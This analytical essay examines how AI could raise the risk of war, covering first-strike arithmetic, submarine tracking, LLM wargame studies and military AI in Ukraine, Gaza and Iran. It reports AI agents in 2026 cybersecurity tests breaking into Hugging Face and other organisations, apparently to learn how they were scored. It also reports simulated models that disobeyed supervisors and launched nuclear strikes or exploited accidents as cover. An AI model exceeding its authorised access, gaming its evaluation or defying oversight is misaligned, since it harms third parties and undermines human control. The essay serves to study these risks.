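Suppose retaliation would do 100 units of damage. Under the earlier break-even formula for a first strike, victory must then be worth at least 176 units if the strike has a 37 percent chance of success, but only about 12 if the chance is 90 percent. The formula exaggerates this difference because it assumes that one surviving launcher could do as much damage as a hundred, though a single thermonuclear missile could still destroy the centre of a large city.

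Assuming that each launcher's survival is independent of the others' may make total success look either less or more likely than it is. If the attacker has broken the code that all the launchers use to report their positions, it will find every launcher if the code is still in use and none if the enemy has changed it. A 99 percent chance that the code still works then gives the attacker a 99 percent chance of total success. If instead the first explosions warn the other crews and exactly one truck always escapes, a different one each time, each launcher still has only a 1 percent chance of surviving, but the attacker never destroys them all. A 99 percent chance of destroying each launcher is therefore compatible with any chance of total success from zero to 99 percent, and only a real attack would show which figure was right.

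A defence that stops some of the surviving missiles changes the result a great deal. If each launcher carries one missile with one warhead, and interceptors stop nine out of ten, an attacker with a 99 percent chance of destroying each launcher first has about a 90 percent chance of escaping without a single hit, compared with 37 percent without interceptors. Fearon replies that AI would have to provide either a successful disarming strike or a nearly perfect defence, but Pimpale is right that an attacker could combine weaker versions of the two. The combination fails if many warheads survive. One submarine can carry as many as 200, and the same defence would let about 20 through.

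### Submarines and missile shields

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, and only low-frequency sound travels far through it. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other. Winter-Levy accepts that AI could combine sonar with satellite images and measurements of the small magnetic disturbances that steel hulls cause. But searching even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of drones, and most current drones can't stay out for long or communicate far without revealing their position. The defender could also jam signals or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Winter-Levy cites a recent paper by Tom Stefanick, who examines such measures and countermeasures and expects missile submarines to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond.

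The satellites Pimpale describes don't overturn that assessment. Radar detects a moving submarine's wake only in certain conditions, and the lasers need clear weather. He acknowledges that satellites would locate submarines only temporarily and that continuous tracking would require underwater drones much better than today's.

A forecast of 20 years assumes a certain pace of research, though. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a scenario in which, by 2030, AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. At that speed, Stefanick's 20 years of research would take two. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last of them went on its first deployment, the science would be fifty years beyond the level otherwise expected by the time that submarine retired.

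This is a thought experiment, and the evidence for it is still thin. Pruet and colleagues say that better superconductors could make very sensitive magnetic sensors practical at sea, and that AI is showing promise in finding such superconductors, but they report no confirmed breakthrough. They add that few studies have measured how much AI speeds up science. Even if discoveries came ten times faster, someone would still have to build the sensors and spread them across the oceans.

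Missile defence has a similar problem with scale. The United States is pursuing interceptors in orbit as part of its Golden Dome programme. Satellites in low orbit circle the Earth, so most are out of reach when a missile takes off. If one in 500 were within reach of the launch site, a fleet of 20,000 would have 40 available, and an enemy could launch more than 40 missiles at once. This ratio is only an illustration, since the real one depends on the orbits and the speed of the interceptors. Defences that wait until later in the flight have to cope with decoys and hypersonic missiles that change course. Fearon considers the engineering obstacles to a perfect shield even worse than those to a splendid first strike.

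### Small arsenals and short windows

Smaller arsenals are easier to destroy. An attacker with a 99 percent chance of destroying each launcher has a 90 percent chance of destroying them all if there are ten instead of 100. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, usually with only one on patrol, so an attacker that found that submarine could hit the rest in port. But Britain is allied with the United States, which is much better armed. North Korea has no comparable protection, but even without its nuclear weapons it could do terrible damage to Seoul, which is within easy range of its conventional missiles.

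The United States already wants to be able to track the mobile launchers of a minor nuclear power, according to Geist and Lohn. Russia and China worry that the same technology could eventually threaten their own, more sophisticated forces. A programme aimed at North Korea could therefore alarm China even if the United States had no plans to use it against Chinese forces.

Larger arsenals may be vulnerable for a while if AI helps the attacker before the defender can respond. In *Converging Risks* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists concludes that the ability to retaliate after a first strike would not automatically disappear if one state controlled a superintelligent system. But it could become harder to maintain if that state sped up its cyber operations, weapons development and intelligence all at once. Fearon admits that the speed of the response depends on politics and bureaucracy,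 which are often slow.

The attacker would also face delays. Satellites, drones and interceptors take years to build in the necessary numbers, and a rival would notice thousands of satellite launches. The rival could move its missile trucks more often or build dummies in much less time. Finding a new way to hack a command network requires no manufacturing, but hacking alone would leave the weapons intact.

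One such window came during the Cold War. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The United States never tried to use this advantage to disarm the Soviet Union. That is mildly reassuring about the next window, although tracking submarines didn't help with the Soviet missiles on land.

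### Mistaken confidence and the race to restore deterrence

Leaders might attack because they wrongly believed that a strike would work. If an AI system estimated a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, they would expect a 90 percent chance of destroying them all. If the true figure for each launcher were 95 percent, the chance of destroying them all would be 0.6 percent. Lalwani doubts that a president would accept without question an AI system's estimate of where all of China's nuclear weapons were. Fearon also thinks a planned attack is unlikely, because few leaders would see enough to gain from one.

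He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. Even a modest chance that its rival could disarm it may be enough to make the weaker state disperse its weapons, give local commanders more freedom to fire them or even attack first. Geist and Lohn therefore suggest that a tracking system that nearly works could be more dangerous than one that works. The workshop participants agreed that the riskiest time would come just after AI made a new capability possible, when errors and misunderstandings were most likely.

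States can prepare for this danger, but some preparations are themselves dangerous. Geist and Lohn describe how Russia, worried about its mobile launchers, reinvested in the Sarmat, a large silo-based missile with several warheads. An enemy can destroy all of those warheads by hitting one silo, so Russian leaders have a strong reason to fire the missile before an incoming attack lands. Fearon's suggestions include missiles that nobody can contact after launch, which he admits would be dangerous. Bombs hidden in a rival's country would be worse, because their owner might lose control of them and their discovery could start the war they were supposed to deter.

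Geist and Lohn propose a verifiable agreement to keep the weapons best suited to a disarming strike away from the other side's mobile launchers. Pimpale doubts that the country ahead in AI would sign such a treaty, since he thinks only the country behind would gain. But the leading country would also gain if the alternative was a rival ready to launch on warning, or one with nuclear weapons hidden near the leading country's ports.

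## Bad advice and accidents in a crisis

Bad advice or an accident could start a war even between states whose nuclear weapons are safe from a disarming strike. RAND lists both among the ways AI could lead to war. The evidence about advice comes mostly from experiments in which language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, run imaginary countries or advise their leaders. In one set of simulated crises from 2026, at least one side crossed the threshold for nuclear use in 95 percent of the games.

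### Language models as heads of state

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues put a single model in charge of all eight countries in a simulation. The countries were named after colours but resembled real states, and they differed in whether they wanted to overturn or keep the world order. On each of 14 simulated days, the model chose each country's actions from a list of 27, ranging from trade talks to nuclear strikes, and a second model described the consequences. Games began either in peace or just after an invasion or a cyberattack. The researchers sorted the actions by severity and used them to calculate an escalation score for comparing games.

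In a test with simulated countries, all five AI models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated in ways that were hard to predict. The countries tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation.

The 95 percent figure comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study of three later models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. They played 329 turns over 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and secretly chose what they would actually do.

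The models chose from 30 actions, each with a score hidden from them. Complete surrender scored −95, a return to pre-crisis positions 0, and all-out conventional war 100. A nuclear strike on a military target scored 450, and a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities scored 1,000.

No model ever chose any of the eight actions with a negative score, even when it was losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the other side backed down only a quarter of the time. Three games reached 1,000, but only Gemini chose that step deliberately. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear action and the program raised it to 1,000 under a rule that simulated accidents. (Any action at the nuclear level had a 5 to 15 percent chance of jumping one to three steps up the ladder.)

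The 95 percent is the share of games that included any nuclear use. Each game involved about 31 decisions, so the figure does not show that AI nearly always chooses to use nuclear weapons, which is how newspapers read it. Payne also counts every action that scores 450 or more as nuclear use, including two, at 850 and 950, that are really threats. The share of games in which somebody fired a nuclear weapon may therefore be a little lower than 95 percent.

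### What the rules reward

In Payne's game, the side that chose the higher-scoring action gained territory in proportion to the difference in scores, and a large enough lead won the game. Whatever one side gained, the other lost. The game therefore had no bargaining range, which in Fearon's model is the set of settlements both sides prefer to war, so the AI models' refusal to concede anything may just have been good play.

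The instructions also encouraged escalation. Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war in a scenario where it was told that the enemy was about to launch, that the side striking first would probably survive, and that success required "decisive nuclear action". A human player given the same briefing might well have done the same.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with deadlines. In open-ended games, it crossed the 450 threshold 17 percent of the time and lost every game against the other models. When the game had a fixed last turn, it crossed the threshold every time and won 75 percent of its games. Payne concludes that a model that looks restrained in one safety test may behave very differently under time pressure. He admits that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, since the games with deadlines were also the ones about surprise attack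 and regime survival.

A simpler experiment suggests deadlines do matter. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), four models played 80 games under each of four sets of rules. War broke out in 65 percent of the ordinary games and in 42.5 percent of those where the players could communicate. When the players knew the game would last exactly ten periods, every game ended in war.

Game theory textbooks, which language models have been trained on, predict something similar. When everyone knows which round is the last, nobody has a reason to keep the peace in it, so nobody can count on peace in the round before, and so on back to the start. Real crises seldom have a last day that everyone knows in advance, although an ultimatum comes close to setting one.

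### One model, three answers

The largest recent test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), covers single decisions. It gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. Variations in country and wording turned these into 9,514 prompts, and each model answered every prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers. They recommended nuclear threats more often, in 8 to 22 percent of answers depending on the model.

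Repeated decisions explain part of the gap between 2 percent and 95 percent. If each of the 31 decisions in one of Payne's games had an independent 2 percent chance of leading to nuclear use, it would happen at least once in 47 percent of games. The rest of the gap must come from the models and how the researchers set up the tests.

Three research teams tested GPT-5.2, and its behavior varied greatly with the set-up. It recommended nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time in Jensen and colleagues' tests. In Payne's simulation, it crossed the 450 threshold in 64 percent of games. In Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), it launched in at least 93 percent of runs in every version of the experiment.

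Touchent's game has two countries, Alpha and Beta, and only Alpha has nuclear weapons. After nine prewritten rounds of escalation, an AI model advises Alpha on the final move, on a scale from 0 (do nothing) to 10 (launch). A launch wins the game immediately, and Beta cannot retaliate. The prompt says that Alpha's leaders expect to win and never mentions civilians. Nine models played 30 times in each of three situations and four languages. Four models besides GPT-5.2 advised launching in at least 68 percent of runs in every version.

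Touchent presented the choice as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. Those refusals are arguably more relevant than the game results, since a model that destroys a fictional country to win a game may be doing what the user asked. Rivera and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by telling their models that the actions would have real consequences. But the countries in their simulation were named after colours, which made it look fictional, and nobody knows how the models interpreted it.

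Small changes to a prompt can also reverse the advice. With neither side ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 percent of the English runs and 17 percent of the Japanese ones. When Alpha was already winning and a launch was pointless, Claude launched in 40 percent of the English runs. Adding an instruction to do all its reasoning in English raised this to 93 percent, and changing "English" to "Japanese" in that instruction lowered it to 37 percent. Touchent suspects that Japanese writing about Hiroshima and Nagasaki has shaped what the models associate with nuclear weapons, though the models never mentioned either city.

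The answers vary even when the wording stays the same. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the options for each of five runs and found that a model gave the same answer every time for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. For 24 percent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who wanted support for a nuclear threat could often get it by asking again.

The models' choices also varied by country. They chose nuclear options in 31 percent of cases when advising North Korea and about 10 percent when advising the United States. This difference may not be bias, since some states do threaten to use nuclear weapons early in a war.

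### Compared with human advisers

Judging whether a model is aggressive requires knowing what people would do in the same position. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues have human players to compare with. The main exception is an older study, *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth, Corso and colleagues. They recruited 214 national security experts, divided them into 48 teams and had them advise an American president during a crisis with China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated teams in the same crisis, with 80 games for each version of the experiment.

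The players chose from 21 possible actions over two moves. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 did so for 10 and GPT-4o for 9. All three models were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to recommend letting a new AI weapon select targets, and all three recommended increasing arms production after the first clash.

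The models were also poor at imitating disagreement. The simulated advisers discussed the crisis in what Lamparth and colleagues call "a farcical harmony", and describing them all as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. This is a serious weakness in an adviser, because leaders in a crisis need somebody to tell them when they are wrong.

The models also did not reliably follow the president's priorities, which were to protect American troops, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. Adding these priorities to the briefing made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on Chinese vessels.

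In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) tested which considerations make a model more willing to go to war. He wrote five scenarios, such as a humanitarian intervention and an attack on a breakaway island, and varied seven facts about each. GPT-4o mini answered each of the 640 resulting prompts 100 times, scoring its willingness to invade from 0 to 100. The average score was 34.9.

High public support at home added about 26 points and a good chance of victory added 23. Heavy casualties, economic damage and international condemnation each subtracted only about 5 to 10 points, and civilian deaths had the smallest effect of all. It made little difference whether the opportunity to attack was about to disappear, which is the main motive for a preventive war.

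Human leaders also care about victory and public opinion, so these priorities may just reflect ours. The differences between models are harder to justify. GPT-4o, a larger model from the same company, had an average score of 2.1. A defence ministry that replaced one with the other to save money could turn a near-pacifist adviser into one that was open to persuasion, without anyone deciding to change the policy.

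All of these experiments leave out the people who would receive the advice. They also make the model choose from a fixed list of options, whereas a real adviser can propose something else. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, the models chose it 19 percent of the time, often to combine diplomacy with pressure. The results are good evidence that language models give unstable advice about war, but they provide little evidence of how often a government would act on it.

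### Who decides on a launch

All the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. The US defence act for the 2025 fiscal year also calls for keeping a human in the loop. In late 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should never have the authority to start a nuclear launch.

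These commitments are difficult to verify because no instrument can distinguish banned software in a command centre from permitted software. Fujimoto and Benz recall that inspectors could once tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical by measuring the neutrons it gave off.

Governments may keep the promise anyway because it suits them. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that politicians would never give up the most important decision of their lives. Autocrats are even less likely to. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a nuclear launch, and a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions. There is also no data from past nuclear wars to train an AI system on.

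This argument is convincing about who gives the order, but the leader who gives it relies on other people's accounts of what is happening. The Pentagon's plan for linking its forces into one network relies on AI to sort and analyse incoming information, and Fujimoto and Benz note that the plan includes connecting nuclear command and communications. A president could keep sole authority to launch and still be reading a summary written by a language model, which could be wrong. Ruberry described an error of this kind, in which a chatbot misidentified a Chinese vessel's cargo, and it mattered without anyone having to delegate a decision to the chatbot.

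The best-known false alarm of the Cold War also began well below the level of a national leader. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning centre south of Moscow received computer alerts that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, could not launch anything himself. His job was to tell his superiors whether the warning was real, and he reported a malfunction. He reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he knew that the satellite system was new. Ground radar showed no missiles. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flames of rocket engines.

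Petrov's doubts about the alarm were reasonable, but how reasonable depended on how likely he thought an attack was before it sounded. Suppose a system never misses an attack and gives a false alarm one night in 1,000. If the chance of an attack on a quiet night is one in a million, an alarm has about a 0.1 percent chance of being real. If a crisis raises the chance of an attack to one in 100, the same alarm has about a 91 percent chance of being real. Three weeks before Petrov's shift, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and relations with Washington were very bad. An AI system that overstated a rival's hostility in its daily reports could therefore make a later false alarm more believable, even if the warning system itself used no AI.

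Time pressure makes such mistakes harder to catch. According to AI Frontiers, leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to check an incoming attack and choose a response. Hypersonic gliders, which use AI to help them manoeuvre around sensors and defences, could reduce that to less than ten. Leaders in a hurry tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials proposed some of the most dangerous options in the first days and had time to drop them.

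A government that expects to lose its missiles within minutes is under the greatest pressure and would also have the strongest reasons to use AI to speed up its decisions.

A promise to keep humans in control can be kept only if the AI obeys. Fujimoto and Benz describe simulations by Xu and colleagues (2025) in which some of the 12 models tested disobeyed a supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes. Like the other simulations, these show only what a model may do in a story. But in 2026, AI systems outside simulations also did things nobody had asked them to do.

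### Break-ins that nobody ordered

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scored. Later in July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*).

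AI agents also entered an Australian government portal without authorisation, and the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) that OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites over the summer.

Politicians in Washington treated these events as failures by companies. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). At the end of September, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. None of the incidents is known to have led to armed conflict.

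A foreign government could still mistake such a break-in for a state attack. It would find an intruder working from an American company's computers with the methods of a skilled hacking team, and might assume that the company worked with American intelligence. Washington could say it was an accident, but it would say the same about a deliberate attack, so Fearon's problem of private information applies here too.

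In Payne's simulation, only the side that suffered an accident knew that the escalation was unintended. Some of the models reasoned that they could exploit this confusion, including one that saw its own accident as possible cover for the nuclear threat it was about to make.

A mistake about who was responsible would probably not be enough to start a war. American officials blamed China for the theft of about 22 million people's records from the government's personnel office in 2015, and Russia for the SolarWinds intrusions into federal agencies in 2020. They believed both were deliberate, but neither led to fighting. An accidental break-in of the same kind would probably lead to protests and sanctions at worst.

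If AI agents entered a network that carries nuclear warnings or orders, the country attacked might mistake the intrusion for the start of a disarming strike, particularly if it was already close to war with the country the agents came from. It might act before the source of the intrusion was known, since OpenAI needed a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents.

The aftermath of an accident also depends on both sides. In the second move of Lamparth and colleagues' wargame, an American AI weapon misfires and kills Chinese militiamen. The next steps that the experts and the models chose depended on whether China then escalated or tried to keep things as they were. The researchers also varied the weapon's accuracy, but this made no significant difference to what the experts recommended.

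To prove its innocence, a government would need more than the new incident channel between Washington and Beijing. It would have to show the other side evidence that is hard to fake, such as the agents' complete activity records, and let outsiders examine it. OpenAI and METR published their reports on the Hugging Face attack more than a month after the break-in. To be useful in a crisis, the same evidence would have to reach a rival government within hours, and sharing it might require the company to reveal a good deal about its most advanced models.

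## Smaller wars that draw in great powers

Armies have used AI mostly in regional wars, where a mistake is less likely to set off a nuclear exchange than in a crisis between the United States and China. But great powers arm the two sides in many of these wars and sometimes fight in them. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) asks whether researchers have been wrong to concentrate on war between great powers.

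They group together all wars except those between great powers: civil wars, wars between smaller states, attacks by a great power on a weaker country, and proxy wars, in which outside powers back opposing sides. They ask whether, as AI improves, these smaller wars come within a factor of ten of great-power war as a source of catastrophe. They don't estimate the risk from great-power war, so they don't calculate a ratio, but they conclude that anyone who believes the gap is large should now have to argue for it.

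Smaller wars can grow into great-power wars, as the First World War did after Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia. If even one in ten great-power wars starts this way, smaller wars account for about a tenth of the danger of great-power war, with or without AI. It is harder to estimate how much AI adds to that danger.

### From a local war to a great-power war

Kempkey and colleagues describe the direct route by multiplying four factors:

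great-power wars per year = N × I × E × (1 − D)

N is the number of smaller wars each year that great powers might plausibly join, and I is the share of these that draw them in on opposing sides. E is the share of those wars that then build towards a direct clash, and D is how often leaders manage to prevent the clash. (Kempkey and colleagues label the result a probability, but since N is a rate, the product is really an expected number of wars per year.)

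They put no numbers on the factors, so the ones here are invented. Suppose five such wars start each year, great powers take opposite sides in 20 percent of them (I), 10 percent of those lead to a dangerous confrontation (E), and leaders defuse 95 percent of the confrontations (D). That gives 5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 great-power wars a year, or one every 200 years. Now suppose AI raises I to 25 percent and E to 12 percent, and lowers D to 90 percent. The rate rises to 0.015 a year, or one war every 67 years. Most of the increase comes from D, because the drop from 95 to 90 percent, though it looks small, doubles how often leaders fail to defuse a confrontation.

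A second formula covers smaller wars that never spread but make great powers more hostile to each other. It multiplies the yearly rate of great-power crises by the chance that a crisis ends in war, and then by a factor for how much the smaller wars worsen relations. If there is a crisis every five years and each has a one in 50 chance of ending in war, the risk of great-power war is 0.4 percent a year. If smaller wars increase that risk by a quarter, the factor is 1.25 and the risk rises to 0.5 percent.

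Kempkey and colleagues use the vocabulary of British intelligence analysts instead of numbers. In it, "likely" means a chance of 55 to 75 percent and "a realistic possibility" means 40 to 50 percent. These terms express how sure they are that a factor will rise, but not how much it will rise, so the same term could describe a tiny rise or a tripling. Several of their main judgements use "somewhat likely", which isn't on the official scale.

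### Proxies, patrons and testing grounds

The most direct route from a smaller war to a great-power war is through proxies and alliances. A Chinese attack on a Philippine vessel near Second Thomas Shoal, in the South China Sea, could trigger the United States' treaty obligation to defend the Philippines. At least six foreign states support a side in Sudan's civil war, and Sudan has offered Russia a naval base on the Red Sea, where American ships also operate. AI could make such situations worse if an autonomous weapon mistook a great power's ship for a legitimate target. Kempkey and colleagues think this route is somewhat likely to make great-power war more probable, though perhaps only slightly.

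India and Pakistan had great-power patrons on opposite sides during the war of 1971, so the claim that this is happening for the first time is mistaken. The Soviet Union had a treaty with India, while the United States and China backed Pakistan. The United States sent an aircraft carrier to the Bay of Bengal, and Soviet warships followed it. The war ended within two weeks, without a clash between the American and Soviet ships.

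Smaller wars can also damage relations between states elsewhere. Military governments in the Sahel expelled French troops and turned to Russia. Armenia moved towards the West after Russia, busy fighting in Ukraine, let Azerbaijan retake Nagorno-Karabakh. AI had little to do with either change. Kempkey and colleagues expect it to matter more through disinformation. They consider it somewhat likely that this is already making relations less stable, and likely that it will in future. But much of the research they cite on propaganda concerns citizens of one country, and presidents have better sources of information than social media. Regional wars also don't always damage relations elsewhere. Trump and Xi held their summit in September 2026 while the United States was at war with Iran.

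Weapons testing is the best-documented route, at least for its first half, in which wars speed up the development and spread of military AI. Kempkey and colleagues consider this effect close to certain. Russia, China, Iran and North Korea exchange technology and battlefield lessons from Ukraine. China supplies an estimated 80 percent of the critical electronics in Russian drones, and improvements to Iranian designs have reached the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon. The United States captured an Iranian Shahed drone and built its own version.

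Kempkey and colleagues are much less sure that this leads to great-power war. Arms races are most dangerous between established rivals such as the United States and China. But drones in Ukraine have inflicted very heavy losses on massed tank attacks, and a technology that favours defenders should discourage invasion. They call the resulting increase in risk plausible but possibly modest.

### Terrorism and loss of control

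Kempkey and colleagues treat the harm from terrorism as the number of attempted attacks multiplied by the share that succeed and the harm each one does. They consider it highly likely that skills learned in war zones will help more attacks succeed as AI advances. They think AI will probably increase both the number of attempts and the success rate by helping attackers plan. They see only a realistic possibility that either war-zone skills or AI-assisted planning will make attacks deadlier. They have moderate confidence in these judgements, but low confidence that AI could help separate groups work together, because nobody has seen it happen.

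Their evidence is about ordinary weapons. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023, but this growth came before the reports that cartel members had joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly drones. Cartels with better drones are a serious problem for Mexico, but they could not kill anything close to a tenth of humanity. An engineered pandemic might kill that many, and Kempkey and colleagues cite a RAND study from December 2025 which found that AI models could guide users through technical steps in making biological weapons. But someone with a laboratory could use that help in a country at peace, so the deadliest kind of terrorism depends less on smaller wars than other kinds do.

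They call their argument about losing control of AI the most speculative and do not put it into a formula. A government at war may deploy a system before testing it properly, let it act without approval because officials are scarce, and then struggle to notice or stop its mistakes. War could also lead to more caution, since a commander whose life depends on a weapon may insist on one that behaves predictably.

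The war in Iran is a partial example. Hours before American and Israeli bombing began on 28 February 2026, the Trump administration announced a ban on the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The military still used Anthropic's model Claude to plan strikes because it had no replacement ready. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites a Washington Post report that the government would have used its legal powers to keep the model if the company had tried to withdraw it. Nothing suggests that Claude was out of control, but if it had been, the military would have had to choose between using an unreliable system and fighting without one.

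### AI in the wars of 2022 to 2026

Both armies in Ukraine routinely use drones that steer themselves at the end of a flight. A reporter for NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) watched a pilot in a test outside Kyiv select a moving car, let go of the controls and leave the drone to reach it. The software takes over for the last 500 metres, so jamming the radio link no longer protects the target. Dozens of Ukrainian units fly this model.

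Claims about how well such drones work mostly come from interested parties. The Fourth Law, the company behind the drone in NPR's test, advertises that its guidance module makes hits two to five times more frequent. Ukraine's defence ministry announced in September 2026 that successful AI-guided strikes had risen tenfold since January, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. That increase may be due as much to the number of drones as to their accuracy. A Ukrainian air force colonel believes that Russia also plans its raids with AI, but Adevărul's *Rusia folosește tot mai mult inteligența artificială în războiul cu drone* notes that nobody has independently confirmed this.

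A person still picks the target for these drones. The Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The best evidence of such a weapon killing civilians in Ukraine comes from Zaporizhzhia, where on 6 July 2026 a Russian drone flew towards a petrol station, hit an apartment building and killed three people. Investigators found no antenna for contact with an operator, but they found an unencrypted computer, a model that sells from 249 dollars, with code listing what the drone had been trained to attack. The New York Times concluded that the software had chosen the target, probably some propane tanks. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) more cautiously describes software that "appeared" to select the target visually. Rob Lee, an American military analyst, says that Russia's automatic target recognition still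 makes many errors (UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026)).

In Gaza, Israel has used software to find targets for people to approve. The army described one system, the Gospel, as a way to produce targets quickly. Most of the dispute is over another system, Lavender. In 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 reported, based on interviews with unnamed intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a name. The army denies using AI to identify terrorists and calls Lavender a database for comparing intelligence sources.

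American commanders have been much more open about using AI in Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, who ran the campaign, said that AI did in seconds work that once took hours or days. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first day and more than 13,000 in 38 days. According to the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, combined hundreds of intelligence sources to recommend targets, with Claude as an extra layer of reasoning. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* (2026) reports that people still approved the strikes. The published totals do not separate the targets that AI proposed from those that analysts found themselves.

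Iran's side seems to have used the same technology. Anthropic reported that a group linked to Iran had tried to use Claude to target American naval forces (CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* (2026)).

### Do cheaper attacks encourage war?

RAND lists lower costs of aggression as a route to war, and AI probably makes single attacks cheaper. If The Fourth Law's figures are right, its module adds at most 20 percent to the cost of a drone and at least doubles the hit rate, so each hit costs at least 40 percent less.

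It is much harder to show that any leader has gone to war for this reason. Russia invaded Ukraine before either side had many such drones, and it has kept fighting despite enormous troop losses. The United States went into Iran with great faith in its AI tools, but it had bombed Iranian nuclear sites eight months earlier. Presidents could also order air wars at little risk to their own troops long before they had language models. In 1999, for example, NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days without losing anyone in combat.

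The evidence that AI makes leaders overconfident is somewhat better. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, who thinks leaders "have conflated speed/scale with military victory". This is one expert's opinion, formed after the war had gone badly, and the software may not have influenced the decision to attack. But the mechanism is plausible. In Fearon's 100-dollar game, suppose A has an 80 percent chance of winning and expects a quick war that costs it 5 dollars. It will refuse any offer below 75 dollars. If the war actually drags on and costs A 40 dollars, fighting is worth only 40 dollars, and A should have accepted an offer of 50 or 60.

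The war in Iran did drag on. By July, Cooper was telling Washington that his forces had hit most of the targets on the list. In late November, Iran was still attacking American forces and had effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz to oil tankers. AI had found targets faster, but none whose destruction would make Iran give in. O'Connor points out that American generals ran short of targets in Korea and Afghanistan too, so it would be wrong to blame the length of the war on AI. The argument that AI has prolonged the fighting is stronger in Ukraine, because self-guiding drones help a smaller army hold off a larger one, and without them Ukraine might have lost a shorter war.

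Whether AI makes wars deadlier depends on how many attacks an army carries out and how accurate they are. If software halves the number of civilians killed per strike but lets an army strike ten times as often, five times as many civilians die. On the first day of the Iran war, a strike on a girls' school in Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. According to press reports citing American officials, the causes were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon has not published its findings. People make similar mistakes without AI. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian deaths, told O'Connor that such errors often come from assumptions nobody questions, and that AI could speed them up. He also said that armies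 rarely ask for software to help protect civilians.

### Why Cold War proxy wars stayed limited

The United States and the Soviet Union backed opposite sides in dozens of wars without going to open war with each other. Kempkey and colleagues therefore count no cases in which a proxy war became a great-power war. That count leaves out Korea, where Chinese and American armies fought each other from 1950 to 1953 and hundreds of thousands of soldiers died. China had no nuclear weapons at the time, but the Correlates of War project, a standard database of wars, classes it as a major power from 1950, which makes Korea a proxy war that became a great-power war.

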